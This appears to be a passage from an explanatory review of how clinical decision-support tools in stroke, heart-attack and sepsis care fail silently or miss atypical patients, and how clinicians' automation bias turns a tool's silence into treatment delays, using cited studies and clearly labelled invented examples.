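# When clinical decision tools fail or go offline: delays in handing time-critical decisions back to clinicians

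## Decision tools in emergency care and what a handoff involves

Clinical decision-support tools are programs that give clinicians warnings, interpretations, priorities or recommendations, and the clinician then makes the decision. Hospitals use them in sepsis, stroke, heart attack and other emergencies where a delay of minutes or a few hours measurably worsens outcomes. Sometimes a tool stops being useful because the network goes down, a data feed breaks, or the patient has a form of the disease that the software detects badly. The handoff is the return of the task to the clinician when this happens, with or without an announcement.

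In an invented example of such a delay, a 68-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department at 2.10 in the morning, unable to speak and weak down her right side. By 2.30 she has had a CT angiogram, a scan that shows the arteries of the brain. The hospital runs software that checks these scans for a blocked large artery and, when it finds one, alerts the stroke team by phone, usually within five minutes. This scan is stuck in a queue between the scanner and the server, so the software never receives it. The neurologist on call checks the phone at 2.40 and again at 2.50, sees no alert, and carries on with another patient. No one looks at the scan until 3.05, half an hour after the alert should have come, when a radiologist working through the night's scans in order opens it and finds the blockage.

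### What the tools do and what their failure looks like

Software that monitors patients for sepsis, the body's dangerous reaction to an infection, runs in the background on vital signs and test results and raises an alarm when they suggest trouble. Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, describe one such system that its developers trained on intensive-care patients and that also passed a test in a community hospital. Many electrocardiographs interpret the heart tracing and print a suggested diagnosis above it, which the doctor accepts or overrules.

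Viz LVO, a commercial product much like the software in the invented case, prioritises patients by searching CT angiograms for blocked large arteries, so that the stroke team can attend to those patients first. Prescribing software makes recommendations, such as a safer dose. Most of it follows fixed rules, and Challen and colleagues name safe prescribing among the areas where decision support has had the most effect. They also describe research systems that learn from past patients how to dose heparin, an anti-clotting drug.

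A working alert tool shows the clinician an alert when it detects the condition and nothing otherwise. When the tool is visibly down, the clinician sees an error banner, a greyed-out icon or a message from the IT department, and knows to do the job unaided. A silent failure gives no such sign, so the phone in the invented case looked just as it would have if the software had checked the scan and found every artery open.

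Tools that interpret or recommend fail differently because they normally produce an answer for every patient, and may keep doing so when they are broken or given bad data. Challen and colleagues call this an "unsafe failure mode". In their example, a program reports a low risk of disease even though some of the relevant data are missing, and the clinician cannot tell how unreliable the figure is. They think the tool should refuse to answer in this case.

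### How often silence is wrong

Three measures describe how far a clinician can rely on a tool's alerts and on the absence of an alert. The counts below are invented and cover 1,000 patients scanned for suspected stroke.

| | Artery blocked | No artery blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the scan | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Tool does not flag the scan | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

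Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag, here 855 of 900, or 95%. The 10 patients with a blocked artery whom the tool did not flag are the false negatives.

Of the 865 unflagged patients, only those 10 have a blockage, about 1 in 87. The tool is nearly always right when it doesn't flag a patient, which is a good part of why clinicians come to rely on it. Relying on it too much is called automation bias. If the feed breaks and no scans arrive, all 1,000 patients go unflagged, including the 100 with a blocked artery. An unflagged patient's risk is then 1 in 10, but the clinician sees the same empty screen as when the tool is working.

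A single sensitivity figure can also hide large differences between patients. *Artificial intelligence in ischemic stroke images*, a review by Liu, Wen and colleagues (2024), reports the detection rates of Viz LVO in a study of 1,882 patients. The tool detected every blockage at the top of the internal carotid artery, 93% of those in the first segment of the middle cerebral artery (the main branch beyond it), and 49% of those in the second segment. Even when the tool is working normally, the absence of a phone alert is therefore very weak evidence that a patient has no blockage in the second segment.

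### What a delay costs

Citing an earlier study, Liu and colleagues report that in strokes where a large artery is blocked, the likelihood of a good outcome falls by 11% for every half-hour of delay in effective treatment. The woman in the invented case lost about half an hour. These strokes make up 38% of strokes caused by a blocked vessel, according to the review, but account for 60% of stroke-related disability and 90% of stroke deaths, so the tools are aimed at the stroke patients most at risk of disability and death.

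STEMI is the type of heart attack in which doctors hurry to reopen a blocked coronary artery with a catheter. Each 30 minutes of delay raised the risk of death within a year by 7.5% in a study by De Luca, cited in *Impact of Total Ischemic Time on Clinical Outcomes*. A much larger and newer study of German billing records, *Time to coronary angiography and revascularization in 575,247 patients with STEMI* (Stürzebecher, Laufs and colleagues, 2025), also linked shorter waits for angiography, the catheter examination of the heart's arteries, to better survival. Patients had a lower risk of death in hospital when angiography began within 40 minutes of arrival than when it began 90 to 120 minutes after arrival. Other factors also affect survival. Between 2012 and 2023 the median wait in those records fell from 73 to 46 minutes, but hospital deaths rose from 8.8% to 10.1% as the patients became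 older and sicker.

Septic shock, in which an infection brings blood pressure dangerously low, is the most disputed of the three. Im, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Time-to-antibiotics and clinical outcomes in patients with sepsis and septic shock*, followed 3,035 patients in 19 Korean hospitals, 601 of them in shock. Among patients in shock who received antibiotics within three hours, each hour of delay was associated with 35% higher odds of death, with a wide confidence interval of 1% to 81%. Patients with sepsis but no shock showed no such trend.

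Other studies disagree about how large the effect is and whether it exists. An influential 2006 study by Kumar, which *Sepsis Stewardship* recounts, found that survival was 7.6% lower for each hour of delay in 2,154 patients with septic shock. *Antimicrobials administration time in patients with suspected sepsis*, an analysis of 2,215 patients, found no significant rise in deaths per hour of delay, with or without shock. All of this evidence is observational, because it would be unethical to assign patients to wait. Doctors also tend to treat the sickest patients first, which can make fast treatment look worse than it is. In the Korean cohort, 32% of those who got antibiotics within an hour were in shock, compared with 17% of the rest. Delay probably harms patients in septic shock, but the size of the harm is uncertain, and the harm is clearer for delays of hours than of minutes.

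These studies counted delay from every cause and did not isolate the minutes lost to a failed tool. Applying their figures to a phone that fails to deliver an alert therefore relies on the inference, which seems reasonable, that half an hour lost this way does the same damage as half an hour lost to traffic or a busy scanner.

### The parts of takeover time

Takeover time runs from when a tool stops being useful to when the clinician acts without it. It helps to divide this time into four parts: noticing that the tool is no help, rebuilding the picture of the patient, deciding, and acting. This division is only a way to sort evidence from very different sources, not a validated scale, and the parts overlap at the bedside.

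In the invented case, noticing took 30 minutes, from 2.35, when the alert should have come, to 3.05, when the radiologist reached the scan. Even then, nobody had noticed that the software had failed. Next, the neurologist has to rebuild an understanding of the case by going back to the bedside, repeating the examination, and asking the family when the woman was last well and whether she takes blood thinners. Deciding means choosing whether to remove the clot through a catheter and whether to give a clot-dissolving drug as well. To act, the hospital has to call in the catheter team and move the patient.

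Much of that work would have been necessary with a perfect tool. The harm comes from the extra time, and here almost all of that time was spent noticing the failure. In other failures, the delay is distributed differently. An outage that everybody knows about takes little time to notice, but staff may then have to collect by hand the results that a screen used to show them. A clinician who is out of practice at reading scans may notice a failure at once and still be slow to decide. A remedy for one part of the delay can leave the others unchanged. For example, a louder error message would not help the out-of-practice clinician decide faster.

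### Where the concern came from

The worry that people take over badly from machines is older than any of these tools. Its best-known statement is *Ironies of Automation* by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), which is mainly about chemical plants and similar process industries. She argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the human operator, including stepping in when the automation fails. Stepping in is the hardest job in the plant, and the automation has removed the everyday work that used to prepare people for it.

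Bainbridge gave several reasons. Skills fade without use, but a takeover usually comes when something has already gone wrong and the operator needs more skill than usual. Operators also need time to understand the current situation. Those in manual plants would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must take over at once has to act on very little information. Bainbridge also cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Alarms can monitor the process instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm itself is not working. She therefore advised that "automatic systems should fail obviously".

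Bainbridge based the argument in *Ironies of Automation* on other people's studies and knowledge of industrial plants, and did not time anyone taking over. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris came closer to doing so in 1995, when they gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that offers advice, and then made the program fail. Slower decisions after the failure were associated with low situation awareness, a poor grasp of what was going on. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively working on a problem to passively following someone else's solution, and people who kept more control over the task lost less awareness. They called the whole difficulty the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Later slides from Endsley's firm, SA Technologies, divide it into detecting that the system has failed and working out the current state of things,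 which is close to noticing and rebuilding.

Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, added that people outside the loop may not know what to do even after they notice the failure. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, applied the argument to systems that learn from data. Summarizing some thirty years of research, she wrote that as automation becomes more reliable and more extensive, its overseers become less likely to have the critical information and be able to take over. She expects AI to make this worse because users can seldom see what the software bases its output on.

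Findings about pilots and plant operators may apply only partly to hospitals, because those workers hand over control itself. When an autopilot disconnects, somebody has to start flying. Clinicians usually still make the decision while a tool runs, and they carry out the treatment themselves. An experiment suggests that this difference matters. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), 30 students cleared moving targets from a screen with varying amounts of computer help and had to work by hand whenever the automation failed. They recovered less well when the computer had been carrying out the task. Doctors who examine and treat patients all day still practise that part of the work, so their ability to act, and some of their ability to decide, should hold up better than a pilot's hand-flying. This is also an inference, drawn from students doing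 a simple screen task.

*Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of loose talk about humans "in the loop", points out that Endsley and Kiris mainly meant a loop of information. A clinician or pilot can make every decision and still be outside that loop, and so fail to notice a problem. In 1987 a Northwest Airlines MD-80 crashed on take-off from Detroit with its flaps and slats wrongly set, and only one person on board survived. The pilots were flying the aircraft themselves, with an automated system that only warned of this mistake. According to Kaber and Endsley, the crew relied on the warning system, but it failed and nobody checked the settings by hand.

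## How reliance turns a tool's silence into delay

The neurologist in the invented stroke case checked the phone twice, saw no alert and stayed with another patient. On most nights that would have been sensible. Clinicians gradually form this habit when a tool works well.

In a hospital without the software, a nurse calls to say that a woman has arrived who can't speak, and the neurologist opens her scan as soon as it is available. Once the software is running, it sends a phone alert for most blockages within five minutes, so it makes sense for the neurologist to carry on with other work until the alert arrives. After some months, the neurologist waits for the alert before starting. Independent checking declines over the same period, because opening a scan early seldom reveals anything that the phone would not have shown a few minutes later. *Black Box Warning*, a paper by Schwartz, Link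 and colleagues (2023) on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites the psychologist Linda Skitka and her co-authors, who argued that people who get automated cues put less effort into looking for other diagnostic information.

By then the clinician takes the absence of an alert on the phone to mean that there is no emergency. *MDEF-AI* (Karraz and Shahin, 2026) calls this inference "AI Omission Trust" and gives reasons to expect it. The more a clinician trusts a detector, the stronger the evidence its silence seems to provide. Under time pressure, a negative result is also a welcome reason to stop searching. And when the result is wrong, the incident record shows that a doctor missed a diagnosis but doesn't mention the software, so the hospital doesn't learn that the tool played a part. The paper proposes the idea but does not test it. *Toward a human-centered digital ecosystem*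 (Mou, Diao and colleagues, 2026) describes the same "false reassurance" in software that monitors hospital infections, also without measuring it.

Some emergency doctors want to turn the inference into a rule. Guidelines recommend that a physician read the electrocardiogram of a patient with chest pain within 10 minutes, which means constant interruptions, and only a small fraction of these patients have a blocked coronary artery. Deutsch, Poroksy and colleagues (2023), in *Validity of Computer-interpreted "Normal" and "Otherwise Normal" ECG in Emergency Department Triage Patients*, studied 2,275 tracings to find out whether doctors could skip the immediate review when the computer reads a tracing as "normal". *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Occlusive Myocardial Infarction from Electrocardiograms Interpreted as "Normal"* (2025) reports that four recent publications have argued that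 they can, and disputes them. The rule would interrupt doctors' care of other patients less often, but it would also remove the one check that could catch a wrong "normal" within minutes.

A missed emergency stays missed until someone looks at the case for a reason unrelated to the tool. In the stroke case, the radiologist came to the scan on the ordinary reading list after half an hour. On a ward at night, the emergency might go unnoticed until the next round of observations or until the patient gets visibly worse.

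### What the absence of an alert is worth

Suppose a doctor puts the chance that a patient has some dangerous condition at 40%, and the tool for detecting it has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%. Of 100 patients like this one, 40 have the condition. The tool flags 24 of them and leaves 16 unflagged. Of the 60 patients without the condition, it flags 6 and leaves 54 unflagged. So 70 patients produce no alert, and 16 of those 70 have the condition:

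(0.40 × 0.40) ÷ (0.40 × 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.90) = 0.16 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 23%

The absence of an alert is evidence against the condition and should lower the doctor's suspicion from 40% to about 23%. A doctor who would have ordered an urgent scan at 40% would nearly always still order one at 23%.

If the tool is down, the absence of an alert carries no information, and the figure stays at 40%. A doctor who doesn't know the tool is down will still lower it to 23%, or to near zero after months of reassuring experience.

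Often the doctor cannot tell whether the tool is running. The right figure then lies between the two, depending on how often the tool fails. The table uses the same sensitivity and specificity for patients at three levels of suspicion. Its third column shows the figures for a tool that is silently down a quarter of the time.

| Suspicion beforehand | No alert, tool working | No alert, tool down a quarter of the time without notice | No alert, tool known to be down |
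|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2% |
| 10% | 4.7% | 6.2% | 10% |
| 40% | 23% | 28% | 40% |

Clinicians come to trust the absence of an alert mostly through low-risk patients like those in the top row, for whom it is right more than 99 times in 100. They then extend that trust to the patient at 40% risk, for whom the absence of an alert is wrong almost one time in four.

Real tools can be this weak. *Human–Computer Agreement of Electrocardiogram Interpretation* cites a study of 200 electrocardiograms recorded before patients reached hospital, half of them from people with a STEMI. The computer reading had a specificity of 100% but a sensitivity of only 58%, so a reading that didn't report a STEMI would lower a 40% suspicion to about 22%. When the computer missed a heart attack, it most often reported that the data quality was too poor to interpret or that the tracing was abnormal but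 unconfirmed. A busy reader looking only for the words "heart attack" could mistake either statement for an all-clear.

The calculation also assumes that the tool gives the doctor new information. If a sepsis alert is based on the same temperature and heart rate that the doctor has already taken into account, its absence should change the estimate by less than the formula gives.

### Errors of omission

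In most experiments on automation bias, researchers give people wrong advice and count how many follow it, which tests for errors of commission. Failing to act because no alert came is an error of omission, which is much closer to what happened in the stroke case. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) tested for both kinds of error in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*.

Researchers asked 120 Australian medical students in their last two years of study to prescribe for nine invented patients on a simulated hospital system. Each case included one medicine that the patient should not have received under any circumstances. A pharmacist rated one of these nine errors as potentially lethal and five as serious. In a third of the cases, the software correctly warned about the dangerous medicine. In another third, it missed the dangerous medicine and falsely warned about a safe one. The remaining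 third had no checking software, and the students knew this. The researchers had told all the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check the drug reference, which they could open from the prescribing screen.

| Condition | Cases in which students missed the dangerous medicine | Cases in which students withheld a safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
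| No checking software, students told so | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Software correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Software wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

The top and bottom rows show the effect of silent failure. The students had no warning about the dangerous medicine in either condition. They missed about half of the errors when they knew that nothing was checking their work, and more than three quarters when they believed that software was checking it. The difference of 28.7 percentage points is a rough estimate of how much the miss rate rises when people aren't told that a tool is off. Telling them still leaves them with their unaided performance, which was poor here too.

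The bottom row doesn't test silence alone, however, because the software also raised a false alarm about another medicine in the same case. Students who had just dealt with that alarm may have felt that they had found the problem. A tool that has gone down completely raises no false alarms, and after enough hours without an alert, somebody might become suspicious. Lyell and colleagues also point out that students with little prescribing experience may not behave like experienced doctors, and that mistakes in the study had no consequences.

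The experiment counted missed errors but did not measure delays. For illustration, if a silent failure caused clinicians to miss 29 more emergencies in every 100, and somebody else caught each of them half an hour later, the average delay would rise by less than nine minutes. A hospital that monitors only average treatment times could therefore overlook the problem, even though 29 patients would each wait an extra half-hour.

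### Errors of commission

Wrong advice can also delay treatment, for example when a program reports a low risk of sepsis or attributes a patient's breathlessness to the wrong disease. There is considerably more evidence that wrong advice misleads clinicians than there is on omission.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) randomised 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. One group received error-free recommendations and scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning. The other group, whose recommendations contained deliberate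 errors in three of the six cases, scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

That gap overstates the harm of bad advice compared with no advice, because some of it is help that the second group did not get. The trial had no group working alone, so it could not measure how much. A larger trial, published by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues in *JAMA* in 2023, did measure unaided performance. The team sent nine cases of acute respiratory failure to 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who worked in hospitals across 13 US states, according to the magazine The Hospitalist. Unaided, they diagnosed the cause correctly about 73% of the time, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Inside Precision Medicine's *Clinicians Struggle to Spot Biases in AI Diagnostic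 Model Despite Explanatory Data* reports that predictions from a sound model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 when the model also displayed an explanation. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered accuracy significantly below the unaided level.

Schwartz and colleagues cite a study of real patients' electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs to control heart rhythm or prevent clotting.

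These findings about wrong advice don't apply directly to a tool that has stopped giving advice. Clinicians can see wrong advice on the screen and compare it with the patient. But wrong advice also pulls them towards a particular wrong answer, which a missing alert doesn't do. The 14 points from the language-model trial, and similar figures, are therefore not estimates of what happens when a stroke alert fails to arrive.

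The most realistic test in intensive care gave a more encouraging result. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a vital-signs monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. The doctors examined six patients with sepsis, chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, and then saw a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI system. When the recommendation was dangerous, they said they would stop it 83% of the time, or 92% if requests for a senior opinion are included.

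Several features of the study made the bad advice easier to catch. The unsafe doses were extreme and nobody had to hurry. The doctors also knew that the system had never been tested prospectively on patients, and each of them had settled on a dose before seeing the advice. In routine work, doctors tend not to have that prior opinion. Eye-tracking glasses, which worked for 19 of the doctors, showed that they looked longer at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but did not spend more time looking at the monitor or the chart when the advice was unsafe. They seem to have recognised a bad dose by comparing it with the one they had already chosen, without going back to the patient's data.

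### What strengthens the bias, and which remedies failed

AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality research, says that time pressure and high workload increase over-reliance. Both are normal in an emergency department. The agency also warns of complacency, meaning that people monitor an automated system poorly, particularly when it is very reliable. The experimental evidence is less clear. Lyell and colleagues interrupted their students during some of the nine cases and made others longer and more complicated, but neither change made the bias worse. They suspected that their tasks were too easy, because a half-finished prescription stayed on the screen and the complicated cases were barely harder than the simple ones.

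A tool with a good track record can strongly influence clinicians' decisions, even when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists graded 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

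Experience gives some protection, but how much varies with the task. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked at brain scans for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst. False alarms cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 63% to 23%, while the ratings of very experienced readers did not change. With only 30 readings in each of these groups, the exact percentages are uncertain. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026) points out that junior doctors gain most from correct alerts and suffer most from wrong ones. But emergency specialists also improved markedly with AI help in subtle cases of collapsed lung, which suggests that they too would do worse if the help disappeared.

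The obvious remedies have mostly disappointed:

- **Telling people to check.** The students in the prescribing experiment had that instruction, and the reference was within reach. Lyell and colleagues add that earlier trials of training about the bias, prompts to verify and deliberate exposure to failures had little success.
- **General education about AI.** The Pakistani doctors' 20-hour course did not prevent the drop in their scores.
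- **Explanations.** In the respiratory-failure trial they did not protect clinicians from the biased model. Jabbour's comment was that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is trying to communicate. The doctors in the simulated ward did not look at explanations any longer when the advice was unsafe.
- **Making the tool more accurate.** This reduces the total number of errors, and it's worth doing for that reason. According to Lyell and colleagues, it also makes clinicians less able to detect the failures that remain.

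Some newer attempts to reduce automation bias have worked. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues randomised 72 doctors, again with errors planted in three of six cases. Half of the doctors saw a reminder of the language model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other models. Those doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, although the confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 13.9. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), warnings reduced the influence of a biased program on people classifying tissue images for an invented disease.

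These remedies generally depend on the tool producing some output. A traffic light has to accompany a recommendation, and trials of interface design generally start from something on the screen. Karraz and Shahin argue that "cognitive forcing", which requires clinicians to commit to their own judgment before they see the tool's, cannot help when there is no alert, because nothing prompts the clinician to commit. That seems too strong for radiology, where a department could require a written opinion before the radiologist opens any AI result, including a negative one. Their argument holds better for software that runs in the background, since a clinician who never receives an alert never opens a result.

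### When clinicians ignore the alerts

However, clinicians override most of the alerts they get from their software, and developers of warning systems complain at least as much about doctors who ignore the warnings as about doctors who obey them. Mou and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the rarity of infections, which make up less than 4% of hospital monitoring data. Software tuned to catch them also flags many harmless fluctuations, so staff stop paying attention.

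The best test of this in an emergency took place in Copenhagen. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) studied software that analyzes emergency calls and updates the probability of cardiac arrest every second. When the probability passed a threshold, the trial randomly either showed the dispatcher an alert or suppressed it. The analysis covered 654 confirmed cardiac arrests that the software had detected.

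Dispatchers who saw the alert recognised 93.1% of the arrests, compared with 90.5% for those who did not, a difference that chance could explain (P = 0.15). Both groups took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest, on average some 20 seconds longer than the software. Dispatchers in the group with alerts failed to recognise 22 arrests that the software had flagged on their screens. Blomberg and colleagues concluded that the dispatchers had not complied with the alerts and should have had more training. The dispatchers had some reason to doubt the alerts, however, because 82% of those in their group were false.

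This result is also the best available evidence against large delays from a missing alert. The dispatchers in the comparison group were used to working with the software, but their alerts silently failed to appear. They did hardly any worse than dispatchers who received alerts, and they were no slower. The finding is limited because they had consented to a trial and so presumably expected some alerts to be missing. More importantly, they did not need an alert to start work. A dispatcher has to ask every caller whether the patient is conscious and breathing, with or without software, whereas the neurologist in the stroke case had no such reason to open the scan. A missing alert should therefore be most dangerous where the alert starts the work, and less dangerous where it only adds information to work already under way.

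The trial also had a real silent failure. The servers were too small for the load, and the software processed only 169,049 of the 226,130 calls, about 75%. Unless an alert appeared, dispatchers did not know whether the software was running. The software detected 85% of the arrests in the calls it processed. The failures were spread evenly over calls with and without an arrest, so the sensitivity across all calls was nearer 64%. Blomberg and colleagues did not compare how well dispatchers recognised arrests in the roughly 57,000 unprocessed calls and in the processed ones. That comparison would have come close to measuring how much reliance on the software delays recognition when it fails silently.

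### How too much and too little reliance can coexist

In the Copenhagen figures, more than four out of five alerts were false. But cardiac arrest is rare among emergency calls, and only about 170 of the roughly 163,000 processed calls without an alert, or one in a thousand, concerned an arrest that the software had missed. A dispatcher who learns from experience will therefore doubt the alerts but find their absence reassuring. Both lessons are accurate on average, but they go wrong when the dispatcher already suspects an arrest or when the server is down.

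Other studies have found the same group of people both accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice. Lyell's students overrode 8.3% of correct warnings while accepting most of the false ones. The intensive-care doctors let 17% of dangerous recommendations through and stopped 29% of safe ones. In breast screening, second readers were more sceptical of AI than of their colleagues. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) found that they had about twice the odds of reaching the right final decision when a mistaken first reading came from AI than when it came from a colleague.

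Too little reliance is also a problem. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave half of 50 doctors access to a language model as well as their usual reference sources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that doctors scored 76% with the model and 74% without it, which was not a significant difference, while the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who did not have it. Simply urging clinicians to be more sceptical would make this problem worse. They need a way to tell when to rely on a tool, and they lose it when the tool fails silently.

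### Why agreement measures reliance poorly

Clinicians can agree with software without relying on it, so agreement rates, which many studies and hospitals use to judge reliance, can mislead. If a doctor and a program each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right in 81% of cases and both wrong in 1%. They will therefore agree in 82% of cases even if the doctor never looks at the program.

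Disagreement with a tool's advice is just as hard to interpret. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical-care physicians written cases of complicated sepsis. Each case had 14 to 16 possible treatments, which five experts had rated in advance. The advice came from a real model and was often poor. Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment chose an optimal one in 56.3% of decisions, but would have done so in only 31.8% if they had always followed the recommendation. Unaided physicians chose an optimal treatment in 47.1% of decisions, and the difference between the two groups could have been due to chance.

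Physicians picked exactly the recommended plan 26.8% of the time, but unaided physicians would have picked it 8.0% of the time anyway. When the advice was poor, physicians who saw it often moved to a neighbouring plan, such as one with slightly more or less fluid, and these plans were far more likely to be optimal than plans further away. Counting only acceptances and rejections would record these decisions as rejections, although the advice probably helped shape them. Several physicians wrote that the recommendation had made them think harder about the patient.

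A better measure compares what clinicians intended before the advice with what they did after it. Festor and colleagues divided the change in each doctor's dose by the distance between the first dose and the recommended one. A doctor who planned 10 units, saw a recommendation of 30 and settled on 15 has moved 5 of the 20 units, or a quarter of the way. On this scale, safe and unsafe recommendations influenced the doctors to a similar degree, even though the doctors said they would stop far more of the unsafe ones. Using only one of the two measures would have given a misleading picture of how well these doctors were protected against unsafe advice.

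Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) add in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that experiments typically show the clinician a case and then a recommendation, whereas many tools in use are bedside alerts or sorting systems, which play a different role in clinical work. They also note that wrong advice can still help if it prompts a test or an early follow-up.

Measures of how often clinicians agree with a recommendation, or how far they move towards it, can't be used for a missing alert because there is no recommendation. The useful measure is the time from the first sign of the emergency to the clinician's first step towards finding it, with the tool working, with the tool announced as off, and with the tool off and nobody told. Lyell and colleagues compared conditions much like these for prescribing errors. Repeating the comparison with practising clinicians in a simulated emergency department,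 and timing their responses, would measure the delay directly.

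## Patients and conditions the tool was not built for

Software can miss an emergency even when every part of it is working. In the hypothetical stroke case, the stuck queue stopped every alert. But when the software runs normally and fails to detect one patient's illness, alerts for other patients keep arriving, so nobody has a reason to doubt it.

A frequent cause of failure is dataset shift, which *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* defines as a mismatch between the people whose data were used to build a program and the people it is supposed to serve. A program learns the patterns that separated sick from well patients in its data, and those patterns may be weaker at another hospital or a few years later. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a review of 86 programs for reading medical images, of which 81% were less accurate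 on data from elsewhere, nearly a quarter of them substantially so. Challen and colleagues add that such programs can be poor at detecting a change in their data, and so keep making confident predictions.

### Why a running tool misses patients

Developers have few cases of rare diseases on which to train a program. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a review of skin examination, gives an example from outside emergency care. In a 2019 competition to diagnose skin lesions from images, the best program's balanced accuracy was 82.0% on a familiar kind of test set and 58.8% on one that better reflected the variety seen in clinics. Diagnoses missing from the training images were particularly hard. Common diseases also have unusual forms. An 80-year-old who takes a beta-blocker, a drug that slows the heart, can have sepsis without a fever or a fast pulse. A sepsis score that depends heavily on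 temperature and heart rate then stays low, and a nurse who checks the ward list sees the patient near the bottom.

A tool can also miss more cases when a hospital's mix of patients changes, even if the software is the same and detects each type of patient as well as before. Suppose a sepsis tool flags 65% of typical cases and 15% of atypical ones. If 90 of every 100 cases are typical, it flags 60 of the 100 (58.5 + 1.5). If the hospital then opens a cancer unit and atypical cases rise to 40 in every 100, the tool flags only 45 (39 + 6).

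New equipment can have the same effect overnight. Challen and colleagues describe a program for eye scans that worked well on images from one machine but not on those from another, until its developers added a step to standardise the images. Changes to the record system are harder to see. Each hospital has to match the program's inputs to its own names for tests and observations. If the laboratory replaces the analyser that measures lactate, a blood test doctors use to judge how severe sepsis is, the results may start to arrive under a new name. The program then treats every patient as if their lactate had not been measured. Doctors still see the lactate on the results page, so they have no reason to suspect that the score leaves it out.

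Blank fields cause trouble because a program needs a rule for handling them, and the rule won't suit every patient. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes a sepsis model at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-based hospital group, that assumed a patient was breathing ordinary air when the field for oxygen delivery was blank. That is sensible if staff seldom record oxygen for people who aren't getting any. But if a patient has just been put on an oxygen mask and the nurse has been too busy to chart it, the model will treat a good oxygen reading as if the patient had reached it without extra oxygen. Late entries have a similar effect. If a nurse measures a low blood pressure at 2.00 and enters it at 3.00, the score at 2.45 still uses the previous, healthier value.

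A tool may also accurately predict something slightly different from what the clinician needs to know. A doctor treating a feverish patient has to decide whether to give antibiotics now, but many sepsis models learn to predict when a patient will meet Sepsis-3, a formal definition that combines suspected infection with failing organs. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians at three medical centres read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the definition. An alert one hour before that point would count as early in a study that measures warning time against Sepsis-3, but in cases like these it would come, on average, six hours after the clinicians would have started treatment.

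### The original Epic Sepsis Model

These problems are best documented in sepsis prediction. Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic developed the first version, a fixed formula, on data from three health organisations. Every 15 or 20 minutes, the model used a patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100, and a score above a threshold the hospital chose triggered an alert.

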